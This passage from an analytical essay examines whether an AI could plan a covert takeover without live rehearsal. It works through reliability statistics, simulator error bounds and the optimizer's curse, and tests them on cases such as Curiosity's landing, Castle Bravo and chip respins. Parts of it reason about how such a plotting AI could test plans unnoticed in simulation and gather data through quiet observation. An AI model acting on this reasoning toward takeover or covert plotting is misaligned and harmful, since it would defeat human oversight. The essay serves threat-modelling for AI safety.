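Testing faster than real use is more promising. If a system receives only one input a month in real use, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula brings the expected test time down to 16 days. They considered this irrelevant to aircraft controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. A takeover plan, however, would run only once, so an AI with a fast simulator could test it many thousands of times first. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very long tests practical. The doubt is then whether the test equipment, and whatever decides that an answer is correct, can be trusted. A million clean runs in a simulator would show that the plan works there,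 but not that it would work in the real world.

These results apply to failure rates far lower than a plotter would need. They also reveal another problem with premise 1, the claim that only live trials make systems highly reliable. Some complex systems are very reliable. Bell's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. No feasible programme of trials could have shown in advance that an aircraft's software meets the one-in-a-billion requirement, so if any software does meet it, much of its reliability must come from careful design. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers who achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

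### Evidence from before the first trial

The zero-failure test doesn't account for what the planner knew before the first trial. A planner who understands the design, or has seen similar plans succeed, should need fewer trials. They can calculate how many fewer with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

The simplest starting point treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) reviews this version of the test. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the reliability is above *r* is

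1 − *r*^(*n* + 1)

It takes 28 successes to make it 95% probable that the plan is at least 90% reliable, one fewer than in the ordinary test.

If the planner has relevant experience worth *m* earlier successes, the exponent becomes *n* + *m* + 1, so each earlier success replaces one trial. With experience worth 19 successes, the planner initially assigns an 88% probability to the plan being at least 90% reliable, and nine successful trials are enough to reach 95%. With experience worth 28 successes, the planner needs no trials.

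That is the best reply to the argument that a plan can't be trustworthy without rehearsal. But the planner has to know how relevant the earlier experience is. Suppose there is only an even chance that the 19 earlier successes are relevant, and if they aren't, the planner knows nothing. Reaching 95% then takes 14 successful trials instead of nine. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between products. They ask, for instance, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building an aircraft's electronic flight controls.

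An observer's conclusion about reliability can also come almost entirely from strong prior beliefs. In another of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million more. Before the test, an observer with a typical prior that leads to this conclusion must already have given the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test barely changed the estimate.

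Rocket engineers credit flight experience part by part. Cross and Vesely consider a hypothetical rocket whose solid motors, upper-stage engines and some steering equipment have already flown on other rockets. They treat these parts as if they had flown five times without failure, and give no credit for the new first-stage engines, separation systems and software. This lowers the estimated risk of failure on the first flight from 13.4% to about 9%. American regulators have moved in a similar direction. In 2000 the FAA, which licenses commercial launches, proposed a fixed failure probability of 31% for each of a rocket's first 15 flights, but it later called that method rigid. The current rule, as copied on the site CustomsMobile, lets estimates draw on similar vehicles and parts and on the team's experience.

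A takeover plan could get credit in the same way for using standard equipment. An AI could study hundreds of past coups to predict how people would respond, but humans led all of them, so it would be hard to say how many successful trials that experience is worth.

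## What a simulation can and cannot establish

A planner can run a plan millions of times in a fast simulator without anyone noticing. How much the planner can learn about the real world this way depends on *model error*, the difference between what the simulation predicts and what the real target does.

### Where model error comes from

A simulator can follow the wrong rules. This happens even in physics, where scientists know the basic rules very well, because exact calculation is often impossible. The electrons in a crystal all repel one another, so nobody can work out what one does without accounting for the others. A full description of just 28 electrons, the number in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom combined, would need 1,000^28 numbers, or 10^84, even on a coarse grid of ten by ten by ten points. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use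 approximations instead, and they judge the accuracy of these largely by comparing the results with measurements.

Nobody has an exact equation for how a society behaves. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), which is fairly optimistic about how well AI could predict things, describes a professor who forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His forecast used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and it was quite accurate. But unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would.

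A simulator with the right rules can still start from the wrong facts. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of China's leaders asking an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The AI would have to know where Taiwan's troops are, what secret weapons Taiwan and its allies have, how good morale is, and whether the American public would support intervention. It couldn't deduce any of this from first principles, but it could discover some of it by watching and reading, which is much less conspicuous than a rehearsal. Observation may not reveal whether Americans would support intervention, because they may not know themselves before the war starts.

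A simulation also leaves out failures that nobody thought to model. In Lee's example of a new rocket, someone might order a part that can't stand the heat, leave a step off the launch checklist, or forget that fuel sloshes in its tank. Engineers could build a simulator that includes any of these mistakes, but if they understood a mistake well enough to simulate it, they could probably avoid it.

### Why small errors can grow

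Even with the right rules and almost perfect information, a prediction can fail because a tiny error grows. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. The ball then hits the curved edge of the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least *d*/*R*. A tilt in the surface changes the ball's direction by twice as much, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. After *N* bounces the error is at least

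*d* × 5^*N*

If the error starts at the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, it reaches 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. A starting measurement a thousand times more precise would add only about four bounces. Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out setting up the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom, so even an arbitrarily intelligent AI would face this limit.

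Weather behaves similarly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) says that a detailed forecast for more than about ten days ahead is worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. It argues that chaos in the brain likely makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. But it acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences as chaotic systems do.

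A planner might get around the problem by choosing steps with predictable results, as professional pinball players do. Heninger points out that they avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Some plans also need only the odds of an outcome, and Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

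Prediction has limits, but people may still be far from reaching them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the best forecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Most of these top forecasters had no special expertise in the subjects. An AI might improve on them by a similar margin and still be unable to predict a particular person's decision a year ahead.

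### How errors add up over a plan

A planner who knows the simulator's maximum error at each step can use a short calculation to put an upper limit on its error for the whole plan. The calculation measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the simulator gives an official a 97% chance of agreeing, the true chance is 96.5%, and no other event has a larger gap, the distance is 0.5 percentage points.

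Suppose the distance is at most *e* at every step, whatever situation the plan has reached. Start with a plan of *H* steps that runs entirely in the simulator. Replace the first simulated step with the real one, then the second, and continue to the end. Each replacement changes the plan's chance of success by at most *e*. After *H* replacements the whole plan is real, so the simulator's prediction was wrong by at most

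*H* × *e*

With *e* at 0.5%, the prediction for a 20-step plan can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points. If the plan works 95% of the time in the simulator, it works at least 85% of the time in reality. For a 200-step plan the limit is 100 percentage points, which doesn't rule out any real success rate.

This is closely related to the *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. The lemma limits how much a strategy's total reward in a model can differ from its total in the real environment. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the model is right about the rewards themselves, the usual limit is *e* × *H*(*H* − 1)/2. This grows roughly with the square of *H*, the number of steps, because an early error can affect every later reward. For a takeover, only success at the end matters,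 so the limit grows only in proportion to *H*.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual limit is too pessimistic for long plans, because it can count more than 100% of the probability as wrong. They track how much the simulated and real probabilities still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − *e* of the overlap survives each step, so after *H* steps the prediction can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)^*H*. For an *e* of 0.5%, the two limits are:

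| Steps in the plan | Simple limit, *H* × *e* | Tighter limit, 1 − (1 − *e*)^*H* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| 100 | 50 percentage points | 39 percentage points |
| 200 | 100 percentage points | 63 percentage points |

A plan can reach the tighter limit. Suppose every step always works in the simulator, but in reality each has a 0.5% chance of a failure that ends the plan. A 20-step plan then works about 90% of the time, and a 200-step plan about 37%.

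Most errors would do less damage than these worst cases. A simulator might get an official's words wrong but her decision right. Errors can also cancel out. If the estimate of each step's chance of success were typically off by 0.5%, and the errors were independent and as often too low as too high, the error for a 200-step plan would typically be about 7 percentage points or less. So the 63 in the table doesn't mean that a long plan would fail.

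Measuring *e* is harder. By the zero-failure test, showing with 95% confidence that a step fails less than 0.5% of the time takes 598 live trials without a failure. Those trials cover only one step in one kind of situation, but the calculation needs *e* to be small in every situation the plan might reach.

Researchers who train AI programs in simulation limit the build-up of errors partly by keeping each simulation short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some studies simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time. The researchers can start each new simulation from a situation the program has met in its real environment. Someone planning a covert takeover could do this for the early steps, which may look like ordinary activity, but would have no real situations from the later steps to start from.

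### Why the best-looking plan is probably overrated

An AI would probably simulate thousands of plans and choose the one with the best score. The simulation's errors are then much less likely to cancel out, because a plan can score well either by being good or by having errors in its favour.

Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this problem for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than estimated. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option will, on average, get 0.85 less than estimated.

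The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment averages 0.54 and the planner picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave average disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant spotted an error in their simulation.

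The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 plans that would each work 50% of the time, and its simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 82%. Similar plans would share many of the same errors, so the overestimate would probably be smaller in practice, but the AI would still choose a plan partly because the simulator happened to overestimate it.

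A careful AI would know this and lower its estimates. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what the planner expected beforehand. If the AI expected plans to work 50% of the time on average, and thought their true chances of success varied about as much as the simulator's errors, it would halve the gap between a plan's score and that average. A score of 82% would become 66%. This makes the estimate less biased, but it doesn't make the plan better, and the AI still needs to know how large its simulator's errors are.

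### Whether the data must come from new trials

Premise 2, that simulation can't replace live trials for a takeover, depends on where a planner could get information about the real world. Lee was answering a reader, Isaac King, who had argued that the real world, like chess, follows relatively simple rules, the laws of physics. On this view, an AI could practise in a simulated world much as chess programs practise against themselves.

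Lee agrees that training in simulation can work for some simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand, with some significant caveats. But launching simulated rockets, unlike playing chess on a computer, is a different and probably easier problem than the real task. Lee argues that making the simulation realistic would first require data from real rockets. Sokolsky makes a similar argument about biology in *Contra EY*, where he expects that an AI would need decades of laboratory experiments to fill the gaps in human knowledge of proteins.

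Thane Ruthenis disagrees in a LessWrong post, *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. He argues that practical experience is useful only because it provides information about how some part of the world is structured, and that anyone who gets this information another way doesn't need the practice. For example, someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe and heard the rules again would see at once that the centre is a good opening move, without playing a game. He says people usually learn by practice because it takes less effort than working everything out.

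His point is logically correct. If *e* is zero and the starting facts are right, a plan works exactly as often in reality as in the simulator. But the rules of tic-tac-toe fit in a sentence or two, and nobody can give an AI the rules that determine how a government behaves. One commenter on the post objected that sensible critics don't claim theory is useless, only that a design needs some contact with reality. The commenter also noted that Ruthenis hadn't named one major technology that people built without trial and error.

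Ruthenis answered that engineers could learn everything they need from small experiments, some of which don't involve rockets at all, and then build a rocket that works the first time. He said they don't do this because it would usually cost far too much. The launch record only partly supports him, since about half of completely new rockets failed on their first flight, though their engineers weren't trying to avoid prototypes at any cost.

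Another commenter brought up Heninger's pinball table. A real table has worn bumpers and an uneven surface, so an AI that had seen the table only in a photograph couldn't learn to play well on it, even with a perfect simulator. A human might need thousands of games to learn the table. An AI could learn it from far fewer, or from a careful scan with sensors, but it would need some data from that table. Ruthenis replied that the scan supports his view, because the AI would get the information without any practice.

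Both sides accept that the AI needs information about the particular target, and that a clever AI would need fewer experiments than people do. They disagree about how much of that information people have already collected. The commenter thought an AI could compress 500 years of research into five weeks if it needed no new experiments, but into only fifty years if it did. The rehearsal dilemma also depends on whether an AI could gather the missing information by quiet observation, which would work for a pinball table but perhaps not for a government's behaviour in an emergency.

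Existing records are also less informative about some subjects than others. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research suggesting that people become real experts only where they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, while intelligence analysts may never find out whether they were right. An AI that learned from old intelligence reports would often have no way to tell which of the analysts' guesses were correct.

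### What AlphaFold shows

Ruthenis's main example of learning from existing data is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had worked on this problem for decades, and AlphaFold largely solved it without new experiments. Ruthenis infers that the existing data contained enough information to determine the answer, and that people had failed to extract it. He thinks the same may be true of designing molecular machines.

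AlphaFold is a poor example of intelligence replacing experiments, because DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. This is the usual reply, but it doesn't refute Ruthenis, who claims only that an AI might not need to do new experiments of its own. Other people had already done the experiments AlphaFold relied on, openly and for their own reasons. An AI planning a takeover could use the same kind of public data without arousing suspicion.

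AlphaFold also had data that an AI plotting a takeover would lack. It learned from a huge number of known protein structures, and DeepMind could measure its accuracy by entering it in a competition to predict structures that laboratories had found but not yet published. The plotting AI might find millions of records of people answering emails or changing their votes, and it could test its predictions on records it had set aside. But it would find no records of a society responding to an AI takeover, so it could not learn from examples of the whole plan or check its predictions against them.

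Sokolsky listed several things that AlphaFold couldn't do in 2022. It gave only one stable shape for each protein, although proteins change shape in the body, and it couldn't handle groups of proteins or molecules attached to them. Part of this list is out of date, because AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with many other kinds of molecule. A commenter on *Contra EY* had expected the program to improve and suggested that an AI could also avoid proteins that are hard to predict, even if this meant building a more complicated design from simpler parts.

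Knowing a molecule's shape is not enough to predict what it will do in a living body. A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* noted that drug companies already use machine learning to choose promising molecules. Fewer candidates fail as a result, but most still do, many of them in tests on mice and rats.

### Waymo's simulated and real miles

Driverless cars are a good test of these arguments because their makers use both simulation and live trials extensively. In 2021 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation.

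According to Lee, simulation gave Waymo's software far more practice than real roads could. Real driving showed the engineers how other drivers behave and what the car's sensors pick up, which helped them check and improve the simulator. The software still had trouble with unusual traffic and with police officers directing cars. Lee thought police officers were difficult because a simulator would have to model their brains as well as their bodies. At the time, Waymo didn't take passengers on freeways without a driver. Lee accepted that its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but concluded that thousands of lifetimes of simulated practice didn't seem to have made the software superhuman.

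That description is now out of date. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 185 instead of 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. These are the company's own calculations, and they depend on its choice of comparison. The benchmarks on its safety site are for human drivers on surface streets.

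So a simulator that can't reproduce a police officer's brain helped produce a car that seems much safer than a human driver. This counts against any version of premise 2 that requires a nearly perfect simulation. But Waymo also drove many more real miles. *Waymo* (Chowdhry, 2026), an article in the trade press, puts the driverless total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars covered about 100 million more in the next six months. The published figures don't show how safe the software would be if Waymo had trained it only in simulation.

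Waymo expands its service in stages, which suggests that its engineers don't trust simulation alone, even with hundreds of millions of real miles to check their simulator against. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to send cars out without a specialist at the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first with only employees as passengers. In Houston it began with people from a waiting list in February and carried more than 100,000 riders before it opened the service to everyone in August. That month it was also about to start driverless tests on freeways in Dallas, the last step before it offered those routes to the public.

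## First attempts against physical targets

Physical targets don't adapt to people's plans. The atmosphere of Mars, for example, behaves the same way whether or not engineers plan to land there, so what they learn about it doesn't go out of date because they act on it. This makes physical projects the easiest kind of first attempt. About half of completely new rockets still fail on their first flight, but some projects that looked harder than a rocket worked the first time.

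### The untested bomb of 1945

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, developed a uranium design and a plutonium design. On 16 July 1945 its scientists tested the plutonium design in the New Mexico desert. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, although nobody had ever set one off. The bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT and destroyed the city.

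The scientists could hardly have tested the uranium bomb, because by the summer of 1945 they had barely enough enriched uranium for one. They also thought a test unnecessary. The design was simple, and they had measured how the uranium behaved in the laboratory and tested the other parts separately. Aircrews had practised the drop with dummy bombs.

The Manhattan Project's scientists trusted the plutonium design much less than the simpler uranium one. Before the July 1945 test, they bet on the size of the explosion. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the laboratory, chose 300 tons of TNT and Edward Teller chose 45,000. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, against a measured figure of about 21,000. They presumably bet partly for fun, but a 150-fold spread suggests that they couldn't calculate the result with much confidence. They used their only live trial on this design and relied on calculation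 and laboratory work for the uranium one.

The Manhattan Project's scientists had already caught a serious mistake in the laboratory. They had based their first plan for a plutonium bomb on measurements of tiny samples. In 1944 they measured plutonium from a reactor, found that it behaved differently, and realised that the planned bomb wouldn't work.

The uranium bomb is probably the best historical evidence that a secret, complicated and untested device can work the first time. It is weaker evidence about a covert takeover, because more than 100,000 people worked on the project under a government's protection, and the July test had already shown that an atomic explosion was possible. The United States could also have tried again if the bomb had failed, since it had the plutonium bomb it used three days later and was making more.

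### Landing Curiosity on Mars

NASA's rover Curiosity weighed nearly a tonne, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers, so its engineers designed a *sky crane*. After a heat shield and a parachute had slowed the spacecraft, a platform with rocket engines would hover above the ground and lower the rover on nylon tethers. Nobody had landed anything this way before. The landing would take seven minutes, less time than a radio signal needed to reach Earth, so the onboard computer had to control all of it, including when to fire 59 explosive charges.

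The engineers couldn't rehearse the whole Mars Science Laboratory landing on Earth, where the air and gravity are different from those on Mars. Before the landing, the project manager, Pete Theisinger, said that if anything caught the team out, it would be "the unknown unknowns" (quoted in David, 2012, *MSL Going for a touchdown*).

Curiosity's engineers could test the parts of its landing system. JPL's *Landing System Drop Test* (2011), a video from the NASA laboratory that built the rover, describes how engineers built a second rover for use on Earth and ran a drop test of the sky crane. Cohen (2013), writing in a NASA magazine, describes more alarming tests of the heat shield. The team had planned to use a material that had worked on every earlier NASA landing on Mars. It did well until June 2007, when it dissolved in some of the last tests. With little time left before the planned launch,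 the engineers switched to a material that had protected a different spacecraft on its return to Earth. If they had relied on the first material's perfect record, they might well have lost the rover.

They also learned much from earlier landings. In 1999 another NASA team had rejected a similar idea because a rover on a rope might swing chaotically. The engineers later learned how to control the swing from work on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. To build the engines, they took apart surviving engines from the Viking landers of the 1970s and talked to the people who had worked on them. They also found a useful film of a Viking parachute test in a retired employee's attic. For several years they invited veterans of other programmes to criticise the plan, then came back a year later with answers.

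Finally, they simulated the landing more than two million times. Each run randomly varied hundreds of uncertain quantities, such as air density. Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* compared the real landing in August 2012 with a final set of 8,001 simulated ones. Curiosity landed 2.4 km from its target, closer than about three quarters of the simulated landings. Every scheduled event happened within seven seconds of its average predicted time.

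A landing came closer to disaster the larger its errors were relative to the margin. In this table, the margin is the gap between the prediction and the limit, and the error is the gap between the prediction and the measurement.

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured | Limit | Margin ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest rotation under the parachute, degrees per second | 53 | 69 | 120 | 4 |
| Greatest angular acceleration, radians per second squared | 10.4 | 10.9 | 37.1 | 52 |
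| Speed at touchdown, metres per second | 0.75 | about 0.65 | 0.85 | 1 |

The last row shows a narrow escape. For most of the powered descent, six radar beams measured the spacecraft's speed. Once the rover was hanging from the platform, the computer ignored four of them because they might have detected the rover instead of the ground. It then calculated the vertical speed from motion sensors and an assumed value for gravity. Gravity at the landing site was slightly weaker than assumed, so the rover touched down more gently than planned. An equal error in the other direction could have brought the touchdown speed to the limit or beyond, putting a heavy load on the wheels and suspension. The engineers had a more detailed gravity model but ran the landing simulation with a simpler one because they hadn't fully appreciated how much the difference mattered.

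Two other surprises did no harm. High in the atmosphere, drag was about 20% stronger than expected, and the spacecraft got through that phase faster than in any simulated landing. If the simulation's uncertainty estimates had been correct, a deviation that large would occur only about once in 16,000 landings. The steering quickly corrected for it. The parachute also opened more than two seconds late. The spacecraft lost 340 metres of height as a result, but the landing site was low enough that it still had plenty of height to spare.

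Curiosity's landing is evidence against the claim that a complicated physical operation needs a full live trial. NASA's engineers made up for the lack of one with tests of the parts, data from earlier missions and room for error, though in one case they were also lucky.

### Castle Bravo and the burning atmosphere

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons. Its planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that the designers believed one ingredient of the bomb would be inert, but it reacted and greatly increased the yield. An earlier thermonuclear explosion in 1952, with a different design, had not revealed the mistake.

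The Nuclear Museum reports that radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles. It contaminated American servicemen, people on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat that nobody had noticed in the danger zone. The contamination caused a worldwide outcry.

Judged only as a bomb, the device worked on its first trial. The error would have been tolerable to someone who just wanted a large explosion, but not to someone who needed to limit the effects or keep them secret. A takeover plan would probably have steps with both kinds of aim, and an AI that depended on power stations and factories would have to avoid destroying them.

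Nielsen contrasts Bravo with a 1946 calculation of whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. The physicists concluded that it couldn't, and Nielsen is glad that this was the calculation they got right.

Luck may be only part of the explanation, because the 1946 question was easier. To predict Bravo's yield, the designers had to include every reaction that contributed much to it. In 1946 the physicists only had to show that hot air would lose energy faster than burning could replace it, so they could make assumptions that favoured a fire and check that it would still die out. A careful planner could also look for steps that work even on pessimistic assumptions. But the planner would still have to think of everything that could make the outcome worse, and Bravo's designers, among the best physicists in the world, missed an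 important reaction.

### The loss of Mars Observer

NASA launched the spacecraft Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. It lost contact with the spacecraft after 330 days, three days before Mars Observer was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked slowly through valves, collected in the pipes and exploded when the spacecraft prepared its engine for arrival. The spacecraft had switched off its transmitter for that step, so investigators had no data from those minutes.

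In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky uses this loss to argue that good theory and careful testing are often not enough. NASA knew the relevant chemistry and physics very well and had experience from earlier probes. Its engineers could spin a spacecraft to imitate the stress of launch and put it in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth would have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

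The investigators also criticised NASA for relying too heavily on equipment designed for satellites near Earth. Such satellites usually fire their main engines soon after launch, so leaking vapour has little time to build up. The valves' good record came from conditions in which the problem didn't show up. The records of Curiosity's first heat-shield material and CrowdStrike's earlier updates were misleading for a similar reason.

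Yudkowsky's conclusion is more persuasive about human engineers than about a much more capable AI. Multiplying a slow leak's rate by eleven months is easy, but suspecting that leak among thousands of possible faults is hard. An AI that could work through many more possibilities might have found the leak without a flight. It would still need measurements of how fast the valves leaked, and it might not know whether its list of faults was complete.

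### Ten years late at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a small target to crush a capsule of hydrogen until its nuclei fuse. Its physicists count a shot as ignition when the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered. They started with sophisticated simulation codes, results from smaller lasers and separate measurements of many parts of the process. The codes predicted ignition, and the laboratory aimed to reach it by the end of September 2012. By then its best shots had released well under 1% of the energy that the lasers delivered.

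The capsule has to stay almost perfectly round while it collapses to a tiny fraction of its original size. Small flaws grow during the collapse, much as small errors grow in Heninger's pinball machine. The codes underestimated how unevenly the lasers would squeeze the capsule and how much other material would mix with the fuel.

The physicists spent the next ten years firing shots, measuring what went wrong and changing the design. In August 2021 they got about 1.3 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, but several attempts to repeat that shot produced much less. On 5 December 2022 they reached ignition, getting 3.15 megajoules from 2.05.

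By then they could also predict results much better. Brian Spears and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that they had combined simulations with data from earlier shots to forecast the December experiment, and had put the chance of ignition above 70%. The simulations became far more useful once there were enough experiments to correct them, as Lee and others would expect. This is the clearest case here of live trials improving a simulation, with a target that obeys known physics and never changes its behaviour in response.

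The physicists' laser had only just enough energy for the job, so they had little room for error. With a much more powerful laser, they might have succeeded sooner despite the same mistakes in the codes. The ten years they took therefore don't show that a cleverer designer would have needed as long.

### How often new chips work

Chip design provides something closer to a base rate than a handful of famous projects can, because companies design many new chips. They simulate each design extensively before manufacturing it, since a faulty chip may need a *respin*, a corrected version that the factory has to make. The industry term for a first manufactured version that is good enough for production is *first-silicon success*.

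The usual figures come from a survey that Siemens EDA commissions from the Wilson Research Group every two years, according to the company's *Industry Data and Surveys*. Siemens EDA calls the survey vendor-independent, but it sells software for designing and checking chips, so it has a commercial interest in showing that checking chips is hard.

Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 5% of the 320 respondents who worked on this kind of chip, or about 16 people, had first-silicon success. In 2024, the figure was 14.4%.

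First-time success used to be more common. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at Siemens EDA, puts the historical rate at around 30% and says it fell to 24% and then to 14%. Some of the drop from 24% to 14% may come from a change in who answered the survey. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Survey Methodology Evolution* says that the way participants were recruited changed with the 2024 survey, which makes earlier results hard to compare with later ones. The fall from 14.4% to 5% came after that change. Foster doesn't think the data support any single explanation for it, though he suspects that chips are now complex in different ways.

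These low rates are striking because chip engineers are unusually well placed to simulate their work. They know the design completely, and its digital logic follows exact rules. But Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that the finished product can still fail even when every block of the chip is correct, the formal checks pass and the software starts up in a simulated version. The remaining faults often lie in interactions between parts that different teams have checked separately, such as the software and the power supply. Netflix's engineers found the same kind of fault between services that worked well on their own.

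Five per cent is still a poor estimate of how often a well-simulated design can work on the first attempt when it has to. Semiconductor Engineering quotes an executive at Synopsys, another maker of chip-design software, who says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that has budgeted for a second version has less reason to delay the first while it looks for the last few faults. A chip may also need a respin because it uses too much power or fails in rare conditions, but it might still be good enough for a plotter who needed it to work once.

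### How much margin is enough

The designers of the uranium bomb and Curiosity understood the relevant physics from careful measurement, tested nearly all the parts and had data from related live trials. They also left room for error. The bomb's designers accepted an inefficient design because they were more confident it would work, and Curiosity's engineers chose a landing site with height to spare. By contrast, the physicists at the National Ignition Facility had little energy to spare, and Bravo's designers had no adequate measurement of the reaction that surprised them.

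Some arithmetic shows why margins matter so much. Suppose a plan works only if 20 separate quantities all stay below their limits. The planner predicts each one with an error that follows a bell curve, and the errors are independent. The planner's chances then depend on how many standard deviations of error fit into each margin:

| Margin, in standard deviations | Chance of crossing one limit | Chance that all 20 stay within limits |
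|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 97% |

A planner can therefore go from near-certain failure to near-certain success by halving the errors and widening the margins by half. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as Waymo's cars also suggest. This is a serious problem for premise 2, the claim about simulation, at least for physical targets.

However, the calculation requires the planner to know how large the errors are. If the simulator leaves out something important, as the Bravo calculations did, a margin that looks like three standard deviations may be less than one. Curiosity's engineers had checked their simulator against earlier landings, but the drag in the upper atmosphere still differed from their prediction by nearly four standard deviations.

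People tell Curiosity's story because the landing was daring and succeeded, so it is weak evidence that this method usually works. In October 2016 the European Space Agency tried to land a test craft called Schiaparelli on Mars, also after extensive simulation. When the parachute opened, the craft spent about a second turning faster than its motion sensor could measure. The computer calculated from the false reading that the craft was already below ground and released the parachute, and Schiaparelli fell from nearly four kilometres. The agency's inquiry found that its engineers had expected much gentler motion under the parachute. Curiosity had also turned faster than predicted at that stage, but it stayed well within its limit.

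Famous failures aren't representative either. Yudkowsky chose Mars Observer to illustrate a danger, and Bravo is notorious because it harmed people. The figures for rockets and chips are better evidence of how often first attempts work.

A covert planner would also find it harder to get Curiosity's advantages. NASA's team could burn samples of heat shield, invite critics and postpone the launch from 2009 to 2011 when other parts were late. Wide margins usually require more material, time or people, all of which make a secret project easier to find. The planner's best option would be to use ordinary, well-tested equipment in ordinary conditions. The physical steps might then be very dependable, which would leave most of the risk in the steps that rely on people.

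## First attempts against human institutions

People involved in a plan can notice odd events, tell one another, refuse instructions, improvise, and act on what they expect others to do. This makes a government, a market or an army a *reactive target*, meaning that the people in it notice an action and change their behaviour in response. For example, when France built the Maginot Line along its border with Germany, the German army went round it.

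A simulation of a human institution can fit all the past data and still be wrong, because the data come from before anyone carried out the takeover plan. As Lee argued in Understanding AI, China can't hold practice invasions of Taiwan to collect data for its simulator.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and the main economic models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this wouldn't work, because the policy would change the relationship it relied on.

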